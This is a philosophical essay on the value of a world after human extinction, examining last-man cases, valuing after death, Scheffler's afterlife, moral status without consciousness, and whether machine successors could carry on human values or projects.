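People may also be judging the man instead of the loss. He seems to kill everything for fun, and we can dislike someone for enjoying destruction even if what he destroys is worthless. Routley's second case addresses this by imagining a large group of people who know they are the last because radiation has made them infertile. They humanely kill the wild animals and the fish, and turn the forests into quarries and plantations. They may have respectable reasons, such as meeting reasonable needs or keeping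 everyone too busy to brood on extinction. Routley thought they still behave badly, and if so, malice can't be the explanation.

The second case removes the bad motive, but the last people still kill animals. Fish and deer can plausibly enjoy their lives, so someone who thinks only experience matters can condemn the last people for cutting those lives short. A case would be relevant to World 1 only if the last people destroyed things that feel nothing, and did so for a decent reason. Few of us would blame the last woman on Earth for burning the last oak to keep warm. We might think it a pity, but that reaction is much weaker than the one Routley relied on.

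Examples involving works of art avoid the problem of animals. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, imagined that everyone was doomed to die next Christmas Day. He thought that anyone who cared about art would feel more regret if some great works were destroyed too. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Another early critic, Don Mannison, asked what anyone could say to a person who doesn't share it, since counting people's reactions can't show which one is correct.

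Mannison's challenge is hard to answer, and the last-man cases don't answer it. They show that many people disapprove of destroying things that nobody will miss. That disapproval could be a response to the value of the things, or a habit we formed in a world where somebody nearly always does miss them.

### Valued at the time or valued at some time

Mannison thought that a world without valuers is a world without values. This could mean that a thing has value only while someone values it, or that it has value only if someone values it at some time, perhaps long before or after. People often confuse these claims, but they have opposite implications for World 1.

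If a thing has value only while someone values it, all value ends when the last valuer dies. The last man would then leave the planet no worse by destroying it than by sparing it. If a thing can have value because someone values it at some other time, a forest in World 1 could be valuable because people love forests now.

Robert Elliot defended this more permissive view in 1978. He pointed out that a thing and the person who values it need never exist at the same time. Routley might want stands of mountain ash, a very tall eucalyptus, to exist in 2078. If they do, the world is as he wanted it to be, even if nobody is alive to be pleased. Lamb agrees that anyone who thinks both that value comes from valuers and that the last man does wrong has to take this view.

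The standard for what counts as valuable could come from us, and things could still meet that standard after we were gone. Poison is similar. A death cap mushroom on an uninhabited island is poisonous to humans because of what it would do to anyone who ate it, and it would still be poisonous to humans if we were extinct.

| View | A forest in World 1 that people once loved | Moore's beautiful world |
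|---|---|---|
| Value needs no valuer (Moore in 1903) | Some value | Some value |
| Someone must value the thing at some time (Elliot) | Some value | Some value, if our preference for it counts |
| Someone must value the thing at the time | None | None |
| A good state of affairs must include an experience (Moore in 1942) | None | None |

Elliot's view allows value to outlast valuers but doesn't guarantee it. A follower of Sidgwick could accept the view and add that, when people think carefully, experience is all they value. World 1 would then contain nothing that meets our standard. The view also needs some way to settle disagreements. The last man wants a dead planet, and if wishes can confer value after death, so can his. Routley made a related complaint when he wrote that whether the blue whale survives shouldn't depend on what humans know or see on television.

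Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), distinguish whether something is valued for its own sake, as more than a means to something else, from whether its value is independent of everyone's valuing. They argue that people confuse the two when they object that a forest could have value for its own sake only if value were a mysterious substance that exists apart from all minds. For example, a campaigner may work to save a wilderness that she never expects to visit. She doesn't value it as a means to anything, but she is still the one valuing it.

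An opponent could say the campaigner must be serving her own interests, since she gets satisfaction from knowing the wilderness exists. Routley and Routley compare this to the old argument that all generosity is selfish because generous people do what they want to do. The objection works only by stretching "interest" to cover anything a person cares about.

### Wanting things to last

If our attitudes can give things value after we are gone, it matters whether those attitudes extend that far into the future. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that they nearly always do. On his account, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being prone to certain emotions about it, feeling that those emotions are fitting, and seeing reasons to act on its behalf. He sees an almost conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If a man said he treasured the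 village choir but didn't mind whether it folded tomorrow, we would doubt that he treasured it.

Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean only that other human beings go on living after one's own death. To show how much we rely on this, he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be dismayed. Few would say that it didn't matter because they wouldn't be there to see it, or start by working out whether the end of all love and creativity outweighed the end of all torture and misery. Scheffler concludes that people care about more than their own experiences and more than getting the best overall balance of good and bad.

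The asteroid would also make many activities seem less worthwhile. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. It might not succeed for generations, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. One or both of these problems would also affect much work on science, political reform and new buildings.

The asteroid kills our loved ones too, so some of the dismay is about them. Scheffler's other case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes that source of dismay. Nobody dies early, but no baby has been born anywhere for more than 25 years. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the people in the novel lose interest even in things that offer immediate gratification, such as food, sex, art and nature. Scheffler conjectures that in a world like this people would stop valuing many of the things they value now.

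Scheffler predicts that we would lose confidence that our activities matter if humanity had no future, and he also thinks this loss would be justified. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers to restore our confidence, either by giving humanity a future or by giving us a drug that makes us falsely believe it has one. We wouldn't regard these as equally good. This suggests that we want our activities to actually be worth doing, and that we think this depends partly on there being people after us.

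The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review, worries that this would leave every human life without value, since humanity will end one day. If our lives can have value only when later people live valuable lives, the last generation's lives have none, because nobody comes after them. The generation before them then has no successors whose lives have value, and so on back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which every investor's return depends on new investors joining.

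Johnston avoids the problem by denying that all value depends on the future. The joy of a meal with friends, or of music, is worth having whatever happens next. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, had already made a similar point about helping people. In his example, a girl has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain, and her father learns that humanity will end in two weeks. If he said there was now no point in pulling her out, the bystanders would rightly be disgusted.

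These replies limit Scheffler's claim without refuting it. If nobody came after us, cancer research would lose most of its point, but pulling the girl out of the well would lose none. Johnston also reports that Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, observed that each of us has a self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue. Johnston adds that a few more generations might satisfy it. If so, crows that learn to smelt copper in twenty million years would add little to our confidence now, even if they could read what we wrote.

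### Whether the successors would have to be human

Scheffler's definition of the afterlife mentions only humans, but some of the activities he discusses could matter to other beings too. A cure for human cancer would be no use to a machine, and only the people I love can have the good lives I want for them. A mathematician, however, mostly needs someone who can understand her proof and build on it. A novelist needs readers, though perhaps not ones with human bodies.

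Traditions are somewhere in between. According to the handout, Scheffler thinks people who take part in a tradition can see themselves as custodians preserving something valuable for the future. A robot could keep the score of a mass in perfect condition. Whether that would continue the tradition or only store it depends on whether the robot could care about the music.

Johnston says he would be as demoralised by a future in which people were docile food for aliens as by one with no people at all. *Homo sapiens* would survive in that future, but nobody would live a life of much value. This suggests that our confidence depends less on the survival of the species than on having successors who care about things worth caring about.

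We can test this by adding conscious machines to James's story. No more babies will be born, but the machines grew up among us and are joining the orchestras and arguing about the novels. Although people would still grieve for their own kind, a composer would have a better reason to finish her symphony than if humanity were dying out with no successors. For many cultural projects, then, the confidence Scheffler describes may need only successors who could appreciate our work, though projects that depend on our bodies or on particular people would still require humans.

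The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler suggested that machines could be our ultimate heirs and carry human values into the distant future. In response, Trisel doubts the value of machines as an audience. He says that if we program them to applaud our books, we are just applauding ourselves.

That seems right about a machine that claps on command, but the argument can also rule out applause that should count. Parents teach their children to love Bach, and a grown child's applause is still the child's own. The difference is probably that the child could have listened carefully and decided that Bach was dull. A successor that could never reject our work would be a poor judge of it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to lock in human tastes forever.

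### The second death

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that human extinction would also affect the dead. A person who dies normally remains part of a past that others can remember. If everyone died, nobody would be left to remember anyone, and it would be as though no one had ever lived. Anders called this a second death. Grelz (2026), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, argues that Anders's 1956 book *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* anticipated later philosophers' ideas about global responsibility.

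Taken literally, the claim is false. If a woman in 1400 hid a neighbour from soldiers, it will always be true that she did, whether or not anyone knows. On Elliot's view, what she cared about could also still confer value. Almost everyone who lived in 1400 has already been forgotten, even though humanity still exists, so if being forgotten is a second death, most of the dead have already suffered it.

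Extinction would still change the situation of the dead in two ways. Nobody could ever again find the woman's name in a parish register and wonder about her, and the work that past people handed on to us would be left unfinished. Trisel notes that someone who has spent a lifetime on a project may want later generations to complete it, so that its goal can be achieved after that person's death. Extinction could make centuries of such efforts fail at once. How bad that is depends on whether people can fare better or worse after they die, which Epicureans deny.

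Non-human successors could prevent some of the losses from human extinction. A later species that dug up our libraries could remember us again after millions of years. Machines could finish proofs we left incomplete and keep a list of everyone who ever lived. But it is unclear whether keeping the list would count as remembering us if the machines felt nothing.

### Agents that feel nothing

World 2 has agents but no experience. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an extreme version, a society with astonishing technology and wealth in which nobody is conscious or has any welfare that matters morally. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. His example excludes moral status as well as consciousness, so it doesn't settle whether an unconscious society must be worthless.

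Someone could defend World 2 by arguing that its machines might discover deep truths, keep promises and finish what we began. On many theories, knowledge and achievement are good for reasons other than the pleasure they bring. Erler considers this defence in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* and grants that we might survive as unconscious machines, and that our lives might even go well, if such goods don't depend on experience and if a person is just a chain of memories, beliefs and desires that a computer could carry on.

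Erler doubts that a life without consciousness would be worth much. He thinks few of us would want many extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, wholly unaware of what we were doing, even if we acquired encyclopaedic knowledge, played the piano brilliantly and finished a novel that no one would ever consciously read. He has the same doubt about a world of systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. Such systems might keep advancing science and culture, but no conscious observer would notice.

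The sleepwalker case tests whether an unconscious life would be good for the person living it, but what it shows about the value of the work is less clear. A dying mathematician might refuse to become a sleepwalker and still hope that her theorem is proved, even by a machine. But she may be hoping that someone will one day understand the proof. If nobody ever will, it is harder to say what she would be hoping for.

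Moore's account of beauty explains how achievement could matter for its own sake and still be worth little in World 2. In *The Ideal*, he argues that the value of some goods differs from the sum of the values of their parts. An emotion like the one Beethoven's Fifth Symphony arouses may be worth very little without any awareness of the music. Hearing the music without the emotion isn't worth much either, but the two together are among the best things there are.

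Moore also imagines someone who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable friends, none of which exist. He judges this much worse than having the same experience with real scenery and friends. Experience can therefore be necessary for great value without being all that matters. Someone who holds this view can regret that the friends are imaginary and also think that nearly everything worthwhile about proving theorems is lost when unconscious machines do it. This seems the most plausible view of achievement in World 2, though some philosophers think that rational activity has value of its own.

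### Moral consideration without consciousness

Erler's examples concern what makes a life or a world good. Even if World 2 contained no great achievements, its machines might still be moral patients. Most philosophers say that being a moral patient requires consciousness, but Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

In a December 2025 interview on Qureshi and Wiblin's podcast, Mogensen gives a reason for thinking that experience alone isn't enough. He imagines a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. It has no thoughts, desires, pleasures or pains. His instinct is that it has no more claim on us than an otherwise identical creature with no experience. A World 3 full of such creatures, if they could somehow act, might be no better than World 2.

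But a conscious being may not need feelings to matter. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who think and form moral aims as we do but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Mogensen agrees with him that it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. Other philosophers hold that only beings with good or bad feelings have moral status. If Mogensen is right, Vulcans must matter because of something other than pleasure and pain. This raises the question of whether an unconscious being could have it too.

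According to a common theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, argues that if this theory is right, there are good reasons to think some beings with no capacity for consciousness have lives that can go better or worse.

This depends on what a desire is. If a desire is just a tendency to bring something about, even a thermostat might have one. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he doesn't enjoy it or think any good will come of it. His tendency doesn't make his behaviour sensible, and it is hard to see how switching on another radio could be good for him. Mogensen thinks that for something to benefit a being, it has to resonate with that being, which requires emotion or some similar state.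 A paperclip maker with no such states could be like the man with the radios, in that filling a galaxy with paperclips would fulfil its goal without benefiting it.

Unconscious machines could therefore have welfare in this sense only if emotions can exist without consciousness. Mogensen thinks there is some reason to believe they can. For instance, a man may be angry for an hour before he notices. But he is conscious in other ways, so this doesn't show that something with no experience at all could be angry.

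Mogensen's other candidate is autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life by rational reflection. He describes an agent called Artemis, who might be a robot or an alien. She can step back from her impulses and judge which of her aims are worth pursuing. Her judgments are coherent and reasonably accurate, and she knows enough about the world to foresee the results of her choices. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. This description doesn't require her to have emotions, so perhaps nothing can be good or bad for her.

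Mogensen argues that we should still respect Artemis's choices. We owe a competent adult more than concern for her welfare. If she wants to spend her savings on a doomed expedition, we may have to let her, even if stopping her would make her happier. He thinks this duty rests on the adult's authority over her own life, so it could apply to Artemis even if Artemis has no welfare.

The condition about manipulation is an obvious difficulty for robots, since people choose how to train them. But parents shape their children's values too, and Mogensen isn't sure how different the two processes are.

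The more serious objection is that autonomy may require consciousness, as Mogensen himself suspects. An autonomous agent has to be rational, and her beliefs probably need some justification. A woman's experience of seeing a cup on the table may be what justifies her belief that it is there. If all justification depends on experience in this way, an unconscious robot could track the cup perfectly with a camera and still have no justified beliefs about it. The robot then wouldn't be rational, and the argument from autonomy wouldn't apply to it. Anyone who thinks a belief is justified if it was formed by a reliable method can reject this objection, and Mogensen regards the matter as open.

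Other philosophers have more directly challenged the usual view that moral status requires consciousness. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, argues that many arguments for this view assume their conclusion, and that moral status may depend on what a mind can do. Shepherd, in *Non-human moral status*, argues more cautiously that the view isn't secure enough to guide policy.

How much this improves World 2 depends on which argument succeeds. If unconscious machines had desires of the right kind, World 2 could contain a vast amount of welfare or frustration. If they had only autonomy, they could wrong one another by lying or by taking control of one another's lives, but nothing would go well or badly for them. A duty to respect existing agents also doesn't imply that creating more of them is good, so people could accept that Artemis deserves respect and still see no reason to leave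 the Earth to a billion agents like her.

Even the line between World 2 and World 3 may be blurred. Mogensen imagines a man who looks out of his cabin each morning, sees a distant shape on the mountainside and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes have always been deer, but one morning the shape is a robot deer that looks the same from the cabin. There may be no fact about whether it is "one of those", because the man never settled whether he meant deer or anything that looks like one. Our concept of pain may be similarly unsettled, because we pick pain out by how it feels, without knowing whether we are referring to a state of living brain tissue or to a pattern of computation that a machine could share. If so, there might be no answer to whether a successor felt pain, even if someone knew everything about how it worked.

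## Whether the survival of agency matters in itself

If an unconscious machine could deserve respect, as Mogensen thinks Artemis might, then perhaps a world with such machines would be better than a world with no agents at all. Some philosophers think the absence of agents would be a loss apart from any lost happiness, but the kind of agent matters. A chess program pursues a goal, yet few people would be comforted to know that chess programs would outlive humanity. An agent that can see that a lie would be wrong, and then not tell it, is a more plausible example of one whose survival would matter.

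### From happiness to rational activity

The most common explanation of why extinction would be bad is that it would reduce the total happiness ever enjoyed. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025), the philosopher Owen Clifton describes two problems with this explanation. First, many people think we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create more happy people. On this view, a couple who decide against a third child haven't let that child down, even if the child would have been happy. Second, losing a utopia seems terrible and losing a dystopia does not, even though the dystopia may contain more total happiness. For example, a utopia of ten billion people whose lives are each worth 80 has a total of 800 billion, while a dystopia of a trillion people whose lives are each worth 1 has a total of 1,000 billion.

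Clifton then considers the alternative view that we should postpone extinction so that rational activity continues. This view doesn't mention happiness or require the reasoners to be human. But Clifton concludes, with regret, that it faces similar objections that are harder to answer. One is that we have reason to make existing people rational, but not to create more rational people. A teacher, for example, should help her pupils think clearly, but that gives nobody a reason to produce more pupils.

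The dystopia is also a problem for the view that only rational activity counts. Prisoners in a labour camp still plan, calculate and argue, perhaps harder than comfortable people do, so on this view their misery makes no difference unless it stops them from thinking. A utilitarian can at least subtract that misery from the total. A defender could reply that an activity is fully rational only if it responds well to reasons, including moral ones, so a camp guard's cleverness wouldn't count for much. That reply also excludes the paperclip maker, which is very good at finding means but never considers whether its end is worth pursuing. The view would then favour the survival only of moral agents who behave reasonably well.

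### Humanity as something to cherish

Frick also rejects the explanation based on happiness, but his own explanation appeals to the value of a thing rather than an activity. He defends the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding a person with a worthwhile life often makes the world neither better nor worse. The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that such neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out harms to people who already exist.

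| Outcome | Ann's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If adding Ben is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people have more wellbeing in total and share it more equally. So C can't be worse than A, because then B would be worse than A too. But C differs from A only in that Ann has one point less and Ben exists. Ann's loss should make C worse than A, but if adding Ben is neutral, it doesn't.

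Frick keeps the intuition but drops the requirement that a neutral addition can never offset a loss like Ann's. On his account, wellbeing has only conditional value. If people exist, it matters how well they do, whoever they are, but this gives us no reason to bring them into existence. By the same reasoning, nobody needs to build happy robots just so there will be happiness after we are gone, though anyone who does build them should care how they fare.

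Frick argues that extinction would destroy humanity itself, which has final value in the way that great works of art, natural wonders and cultures do. Responding properly to such value includes wanting the thing to survive, much as Scheffler says of valuing in general. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that we can value something without wanting it to last forever, as when we savour a concert, whereas we cherish a person or a language. Frick's argument therefore depends on humanity being more like a language than a concert. That seems right for at least the next few centuries, since nobody knows what a fitting end for humanity would be.

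He deliberately leaves open how strong our reasons to sustain humanity are and exactly what they require of us. But he says they favour humanity surviving in a flourishing state, rather than a future in which it "grimly soldiers on".

A machine civilization could have all the special human capacities that Frick lists, such as language and sensitivity to moral reasons, so it might have final value too. But cherishing something usually means wanting to keep that particular thing. If a cathedral burns down, it is still a loss even if an equally fine one stands elsewhere. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose work Frick cites, argued for conserving valuable things in general, even when something slightly better could replace them.

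Final value can also depend on a thing's history. A woman may treasure her grandmother's wedding ring for its own sake and feel nothing for an identical ring. If humanity is valuable in this way, a perfect imitation would lack what we valued. Frick's argument therefore most strongly supports human survival. It gives some support to the survival of moral agents who share our capacities, especially if they also share our history, and almost none to the survival of a machine that can only pursue a goal.

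### A duty to keep responsible beings in existence

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued for a duty that doesn't depend on anyone's attachment to humanity. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he held that our first duty is to ensure that there are human beings. Humans can take responsibility for what they do, and as far as we know nothing else can. Jonas thought that the existence of this ability is good and that whoever has it is responsible for preserving it. In his view, we owe this to what he called the idea of Man, not to future people, who have no right to be born. He also thought later people must be able to live genuinely human lives, which a population drugged into permanent contentment presumably could not do.

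It is hard to derive a duty to keep responsible beings in existence from the fact that they have responsibilities. Someone who makes promises should keep them, but it doesn't follow that she must ensure there will always be people to make promises. Jonas can establish the duty only by assuming that responsibility is worth having in the world for its own sake, which a sceptic doubts. He supported this assumption with the broader claim that living things have purposes and that a world with purposes is better than one without. But that would be a reason to preserve beetles as well as people, not responsible beings in particular.

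It seems that a machine could fulfil Jonas's duty if it could answer for its actions, but Jonas was sceptical about machines. In an earlier critique of cybernetics, he argued that a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship serves the purposes of the people who fired it and has none of its own. What happens matters to an animal, unlike the torpedo, because the animal has to keep finding food or die. By this standard, the paperclip maker might be no different from the torpedo. A self-sufficient AI population is a less clear case, since it would also have to keep finding materials and energy or stop. Whether it would then have something at stake, or only imitate having something at stake, depends on how the disputes about desire and consciousness are resolved.

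Ord gives a more practical reason to care about moral agents. In *The Precipice*, he suggests that humans may be the only ones in the universe. If so, only we can deliberately make it more just or protect what is good in it, and after our extinction anything good would happen by luck. For instance, land plants on Earth will probably die out within two billion years, and only agents with spacecraft could move life elsewhere before then.

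This argument depends on facts about biology and astronomy. If no species on Earth would ever replace us and nobody lives in other galaxies, losing humanity means losing every moral agent there will ever be. The roughly 55% chance that another technological species evolves here only partly weakens the argument, because such a species might have little interest in justice. The loud civilizations that Hanson and colleagues describe weaken it only if some of them are moral agents and can reach the places that need help.

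Ord's argument also makes moral agents valuable mainly for what they can do. On a lifeless planet they would have no one to help, but on an Earth full of animals that can suffer, their help might be badly needed. Their presence doesn't guarantee that animals will be treated well, though, since humans have used their agency to run factory farms as well as wildlife reserves. A kind and competent machine could do the work Ord has in mind as well as people could, and perhaps more reliably.

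A bolder version says that value itself would end with us. In the FUTURES Podcast episode *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan describes how Enlightenment thinkers came to believe that everything we care about depends on our own activity, with nothing beyond us to secure it, and then began to worry that value would end if we disappeared. But if value did end with us, nothing about the world afterwards would be bad either. If our present standards still apply after we are gone, as on Elliot's view, a good machine could meet them too.

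The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* quotes the pro-extinctionist David Benatar asking what is "so special" about a world with moral agents and rational deliberators in it. Ord can answer by naming useful things that only such agents can do. Jonas has to say that their existence is special in itself, and it's hard to see what he could add to persuade someone who disagrees.

### Unfinished business

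In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it was exciting and some of humanity's long-term endeavours weren't complete. He didn't think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, and he regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) turns Bennett's remark into an argument that others might have reason to accept.

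Knutzen begins by noting that human progress sped up only recently. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, while people took about 250 years to get from discovering cells to decoding the human genome and editing genes. Humanity doesn't seem to have run out of things to do.

Knutzen's argument from unfinished business applies only to projects with a goal that people could reach or get closer to. Science is the main example, since it aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art probably has no such goal. Knutzen cites a story that Picasso came out of the Lascaux caves and said we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. People may have good reason to keep making art, but they can't finish it. Knutzen calls the value of keeping something going "perpetuation-value" and the value of getting nearer to a worthwhile goal "progress-value".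 Scheffler's argument that valuing things involves wanting them to last is mostly about perpetuation, while Knutzen's is about progress and so gives history a direction and possibly an end.

The goal also has to be worth reaching. A climber has no reason to finish a pointless climb just because she has started. And it has to be a goal that could make us want humanity to continue, which Knutzen thinks rules out purely moral aims. If there are people, we should make sure that nobody goes hungry, but we don't need people to exist so that they can be fed. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to carry on, even though feeding people may be far more urgent.

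Knutzen compares two futures to separate the value of progress from the value of welfare. In one, humanity lasts longer but achieves little, while in the other it has a shorter history but reaches its full cultural potential. People are equally well off on average in both, so the longer future contains more welfare. Many of us would still feel some pull towards the shorter one. Knutzen takes this as evidence that we want the future to be meaningful as well as happy, but doesn't say how much weight meaning should get.

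One worry is that nobody benefits from progress as such. Knutzen imagines people standing in a chain with lights that form a beautiful pattern visible only from space. If nobody will ever see the pattern and the participants get nothing out of it, the exercise is pointless. Knutzen replies that science is different because it aims at something valuable, gives meaning to participants' lives, and is something people can identify with.

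Whether a machine could finish our projects depends on which of these features matters. Knutzen compares cross-generational projects to a relay race so long that most of the runners die before it ends. Everyone on the team wins when the last runner crosses the line. Knutzen writes of future humans carrying the baton, but no particular human has to carry it, and the goal of understanding nature isn't specific to our species. An AI that learned physics from our papers and went on to complete it would have taken the baton from us. Aliens who completed physics a million years ago would have understood nature, but they were never on our team, so their success wouldn't complete anything we began. The crows could join the team if they dug up our libraries, even after a gap of twenty million years.

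Consciousness also matters here. Suppose the AI feels nothing and everyone who could read its results is dead. If understanding requires experience, the AI has produced a correct theory that nobody understands, which is uncomfortably close to the chain of lights. If understanding only requires being able to explain and predict, the work is finished. But even then the AI would get no meaning from taking part, so much of Knutzen's reply to the worry would no longer apply. The argument most clearly supports conscious successors who take up our projects, whether or not they are human.

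The argument would also support them for only a limited time. Knutzen accepts that this reason to avoid extinction wouldn't exist if humanity had never taken on any goal-directed projects, or had completed them all. If machines working alongside us were about to finish science, each discovery they made would weaken this reason for us to survive. Knutzen therefore offers the argument as one explanation among several of why extinction would be bad.

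### Debts to the dead

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argued in 2020 that extinction could wrong people who have already died. In the passage that Fanciullo quotes, they say that past people made grave sacrifices for the long-term future of our species, and that these sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. Letting humanity die out would throw away what those people gave up a great deal to provide.

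The argument works best for sacrifices that haven't yet paid off. The people who spent their careers eradicating smallpox have already saved millions of lives, and extinction next year wouldn't make their work worthless. But if a couple went without comforts to plant an oak forest for people three centuries later, extinction next year would defeat the purpose of their sacrifice. Even then, it isn't clear that a sacrifice alone creates an obligation for us, since people have also died for empires that nobody has a duty to restore.

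Finneron-Burns replied in 2022 that Kaczmarek and Beard do not make clear what would count as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thinks they rely on the doubtful idea that people benefit from being brought into existence. Knutzen is also sceptical of appeals to the past and keeps the case for finishing science separate from them, so a physicist today may want the work finished even if she thinks she owes Newton nothing.

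A non-human successor could fulfill some obligations more easily than others. Anyone can repay a bank loan, but a man who promised his dying friend to look after her children can't keep the promise by looking after someone else's. If the couple planted the forest so that somebody would one day enjoy it, conscious robots walking there might be enough. If they planted it for their descendants, the robots would qualify only if they counted as descendants. Robots that felt nothing couldn't enjoy the forest, so they wouldn't meet the requirement that somebody's life be worth living. World 2 could perhaps finish our physics without fulfilling this obligation.

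### Nobody to complain

Finneron-Burns is a contractualist and counts only harms to people who exist and can object, so she doesn't think the end of rational life is what makes extinction wrong. Someone who objects only that the universe will contain no more reasoning isn't objecting to anything that happens to them or to anyone else.

A colleague suggested a way around this, using Crake, a character in Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* who sets out to destroy humanity for the sake of the environment. Crake cares about nature so much that he can't live a fulfilling life while people are ruining it, so an impersonal value might give him a personal reason to destroy humanity. Finneron-Burns answers that, even if it does, his victims' reasons not to be killed would outweigh his. The same argument could help someone who has devoted her life to keeping reason alive in the universe. She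 might have a personal complaint if others let it die, but the complaint would be about her life and would disappear if she stopped caring.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge the assumption that people who might never exist have no claim to be created. They draw on Parfit's idea that existing can be good for a person without being better for that person than never existing. Finneron-Burns had pointed out that every combination of sperm and egg is a possible person, so if all possible people had such claims, we would constantly be wronging almost all of them. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that these claims needn't be as strong as those of living people. This reduces the problem, but digital minds would enlarge it again, because a computer could create a happy mind by copying a file. Even very weak claims from trillions of possible copies might outweigh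 the claims of everyone alive.

Contractualism is a theory of what we owe to one another, so a contractualist can think that something is a great pity without thinking that it wrongs anybody. Finneron-Burns's argument is therefore compatible with Frick's view that humanity is worth cherishing, provided that losing it isn't what makes extinction wrong. The argument also applies equally to machines and humans. Failing to create a machine successor would wrong nobody, but a successor that existed and could object to how others treated it might have complaints of its own.

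### When, rather than whether

Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do. Even if our descendants escape the dying Sun, the stars will go out and leave too little energy for life. *On becoming extinct* (Lenman 2002) argues that the timing of extinction makes no difference from an impersonal point of view. Some generation has to be the last, and it will see its projects cut short whether it lives in 2100 or in the year two million. Lenman thinks it is reasonable to want to postpone extinction for more personal reasons. We want successors who will think about us and our work, much as people want children.

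In *A good exit*, Handfield agrees that every history of the species has a last generation, but argues that at any given date the effects on particular people favour delaying extinction. Suppose humanity could end in 2100 or in 2200. Waiting until 2200 is better for the people of 2100, because others will continue their work. The people of 2200 then become the last generation, but they can't complain that an earlier extinction would have been better for them, since they wouldn't have existed. The same reasoning applies to a choice between 2200 and 2300.

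Handfield thinks these are the most powerful reasons we have for prolonging the species, and that they have special force for the generation whose projects are at stake. Impartial reasons might eventually count against prolonging it. If future lives were going to be wretched enough, it would be better for nobody to live them, and Handfield expects this situation to become more likely the longer the species lasts. A late generation might then face a tragic choice between its own hopes and a duty to have no descendants.

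Lenman's claim that timing doesn't matter is hard to accept for anyone who counts the good lives lived in the meantime. A species that lasts another million happy years contains more of those lives, even though it ends in the same way. Timing also matters on Knutzen's view, because extinction even a day before we understood nature would leave that work unfinished. Lenman is more persuasive about the wish for successors. If people want someone to think about them and their work, they want an audience with particular interests. A conscious AI that loved our music could satisfy that wish, unlike even the longest-lasting paperclip maker.

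### How much an extra value could weigh

Fanciullo thinks that views like Frick's, on which humanity has final value, face a problem when we ask how much that value counts. If all future people were going to be miserable, extinction would be better, so humanity's final value can't outweigh unlimited suffering. Presumably extinction would also be better if every life would be just barely not worth living. But survival is better if every life would be just barely worth living. Fanciullo lines up the futures between these last two, changing one life at a time.

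Suppose 1,000 people will ever live, each with a life that is either slightly good (+1) or slightly bad (−1), and let V be the final value that humanity's survival adds. With 500 good lives and 500 bad ones, total welfare is zero. Changing one good life to a bad one lowers the total to −2. If this future is no better than extinction, V is at most 2, the difference in value between one good life and one bad one.

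If the future with a total of −2 is still better than extinction, V is greater than 2, but at some lower total survival stops being better. If V is 100, survival is better than extinction with 549 bad lives but not with 550. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to pick 100 over 40 or 300.

One reply is that some futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo borrows Parfit's example of Einstein and Bach. Neither was clearly the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have made him the greater one, so they weren't exactly equal either. A future with slightly negative welfare might compare with extinction in this imprecise way. But a future of nothing but bad lives would still be worse than extinction, so if futures are ordered from better to worse, one of them must be the first that is worse than extinction, and choosing it looks arbitrary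 too.

The difficulty is real, but it may also count against ordinary judgments that seem sound. People often weigh different values without being able to say exactly when one outweighs another. Nobody can say how many minutes of delay to a city's traffic would justify refusing to stop for an ambulance, but that doesn't mean the patient's life has almost no value. Fanciullo's preferred view, which counts only welfare, has a principled place to draw the line, at zero. But someone still has to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain before the totals mean anything.

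In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo is more sympathetic to the idea that humanity's survival has extra value. On unconditional views, survival has this value whatever happens, while on conditional views it does so only if some condition holds, such as future people having good enough lives. Fanciullo now argues that recent objections cause problems for unconditional views, but that many conditional views avoid them entirely, though conditional views face a further challenge.

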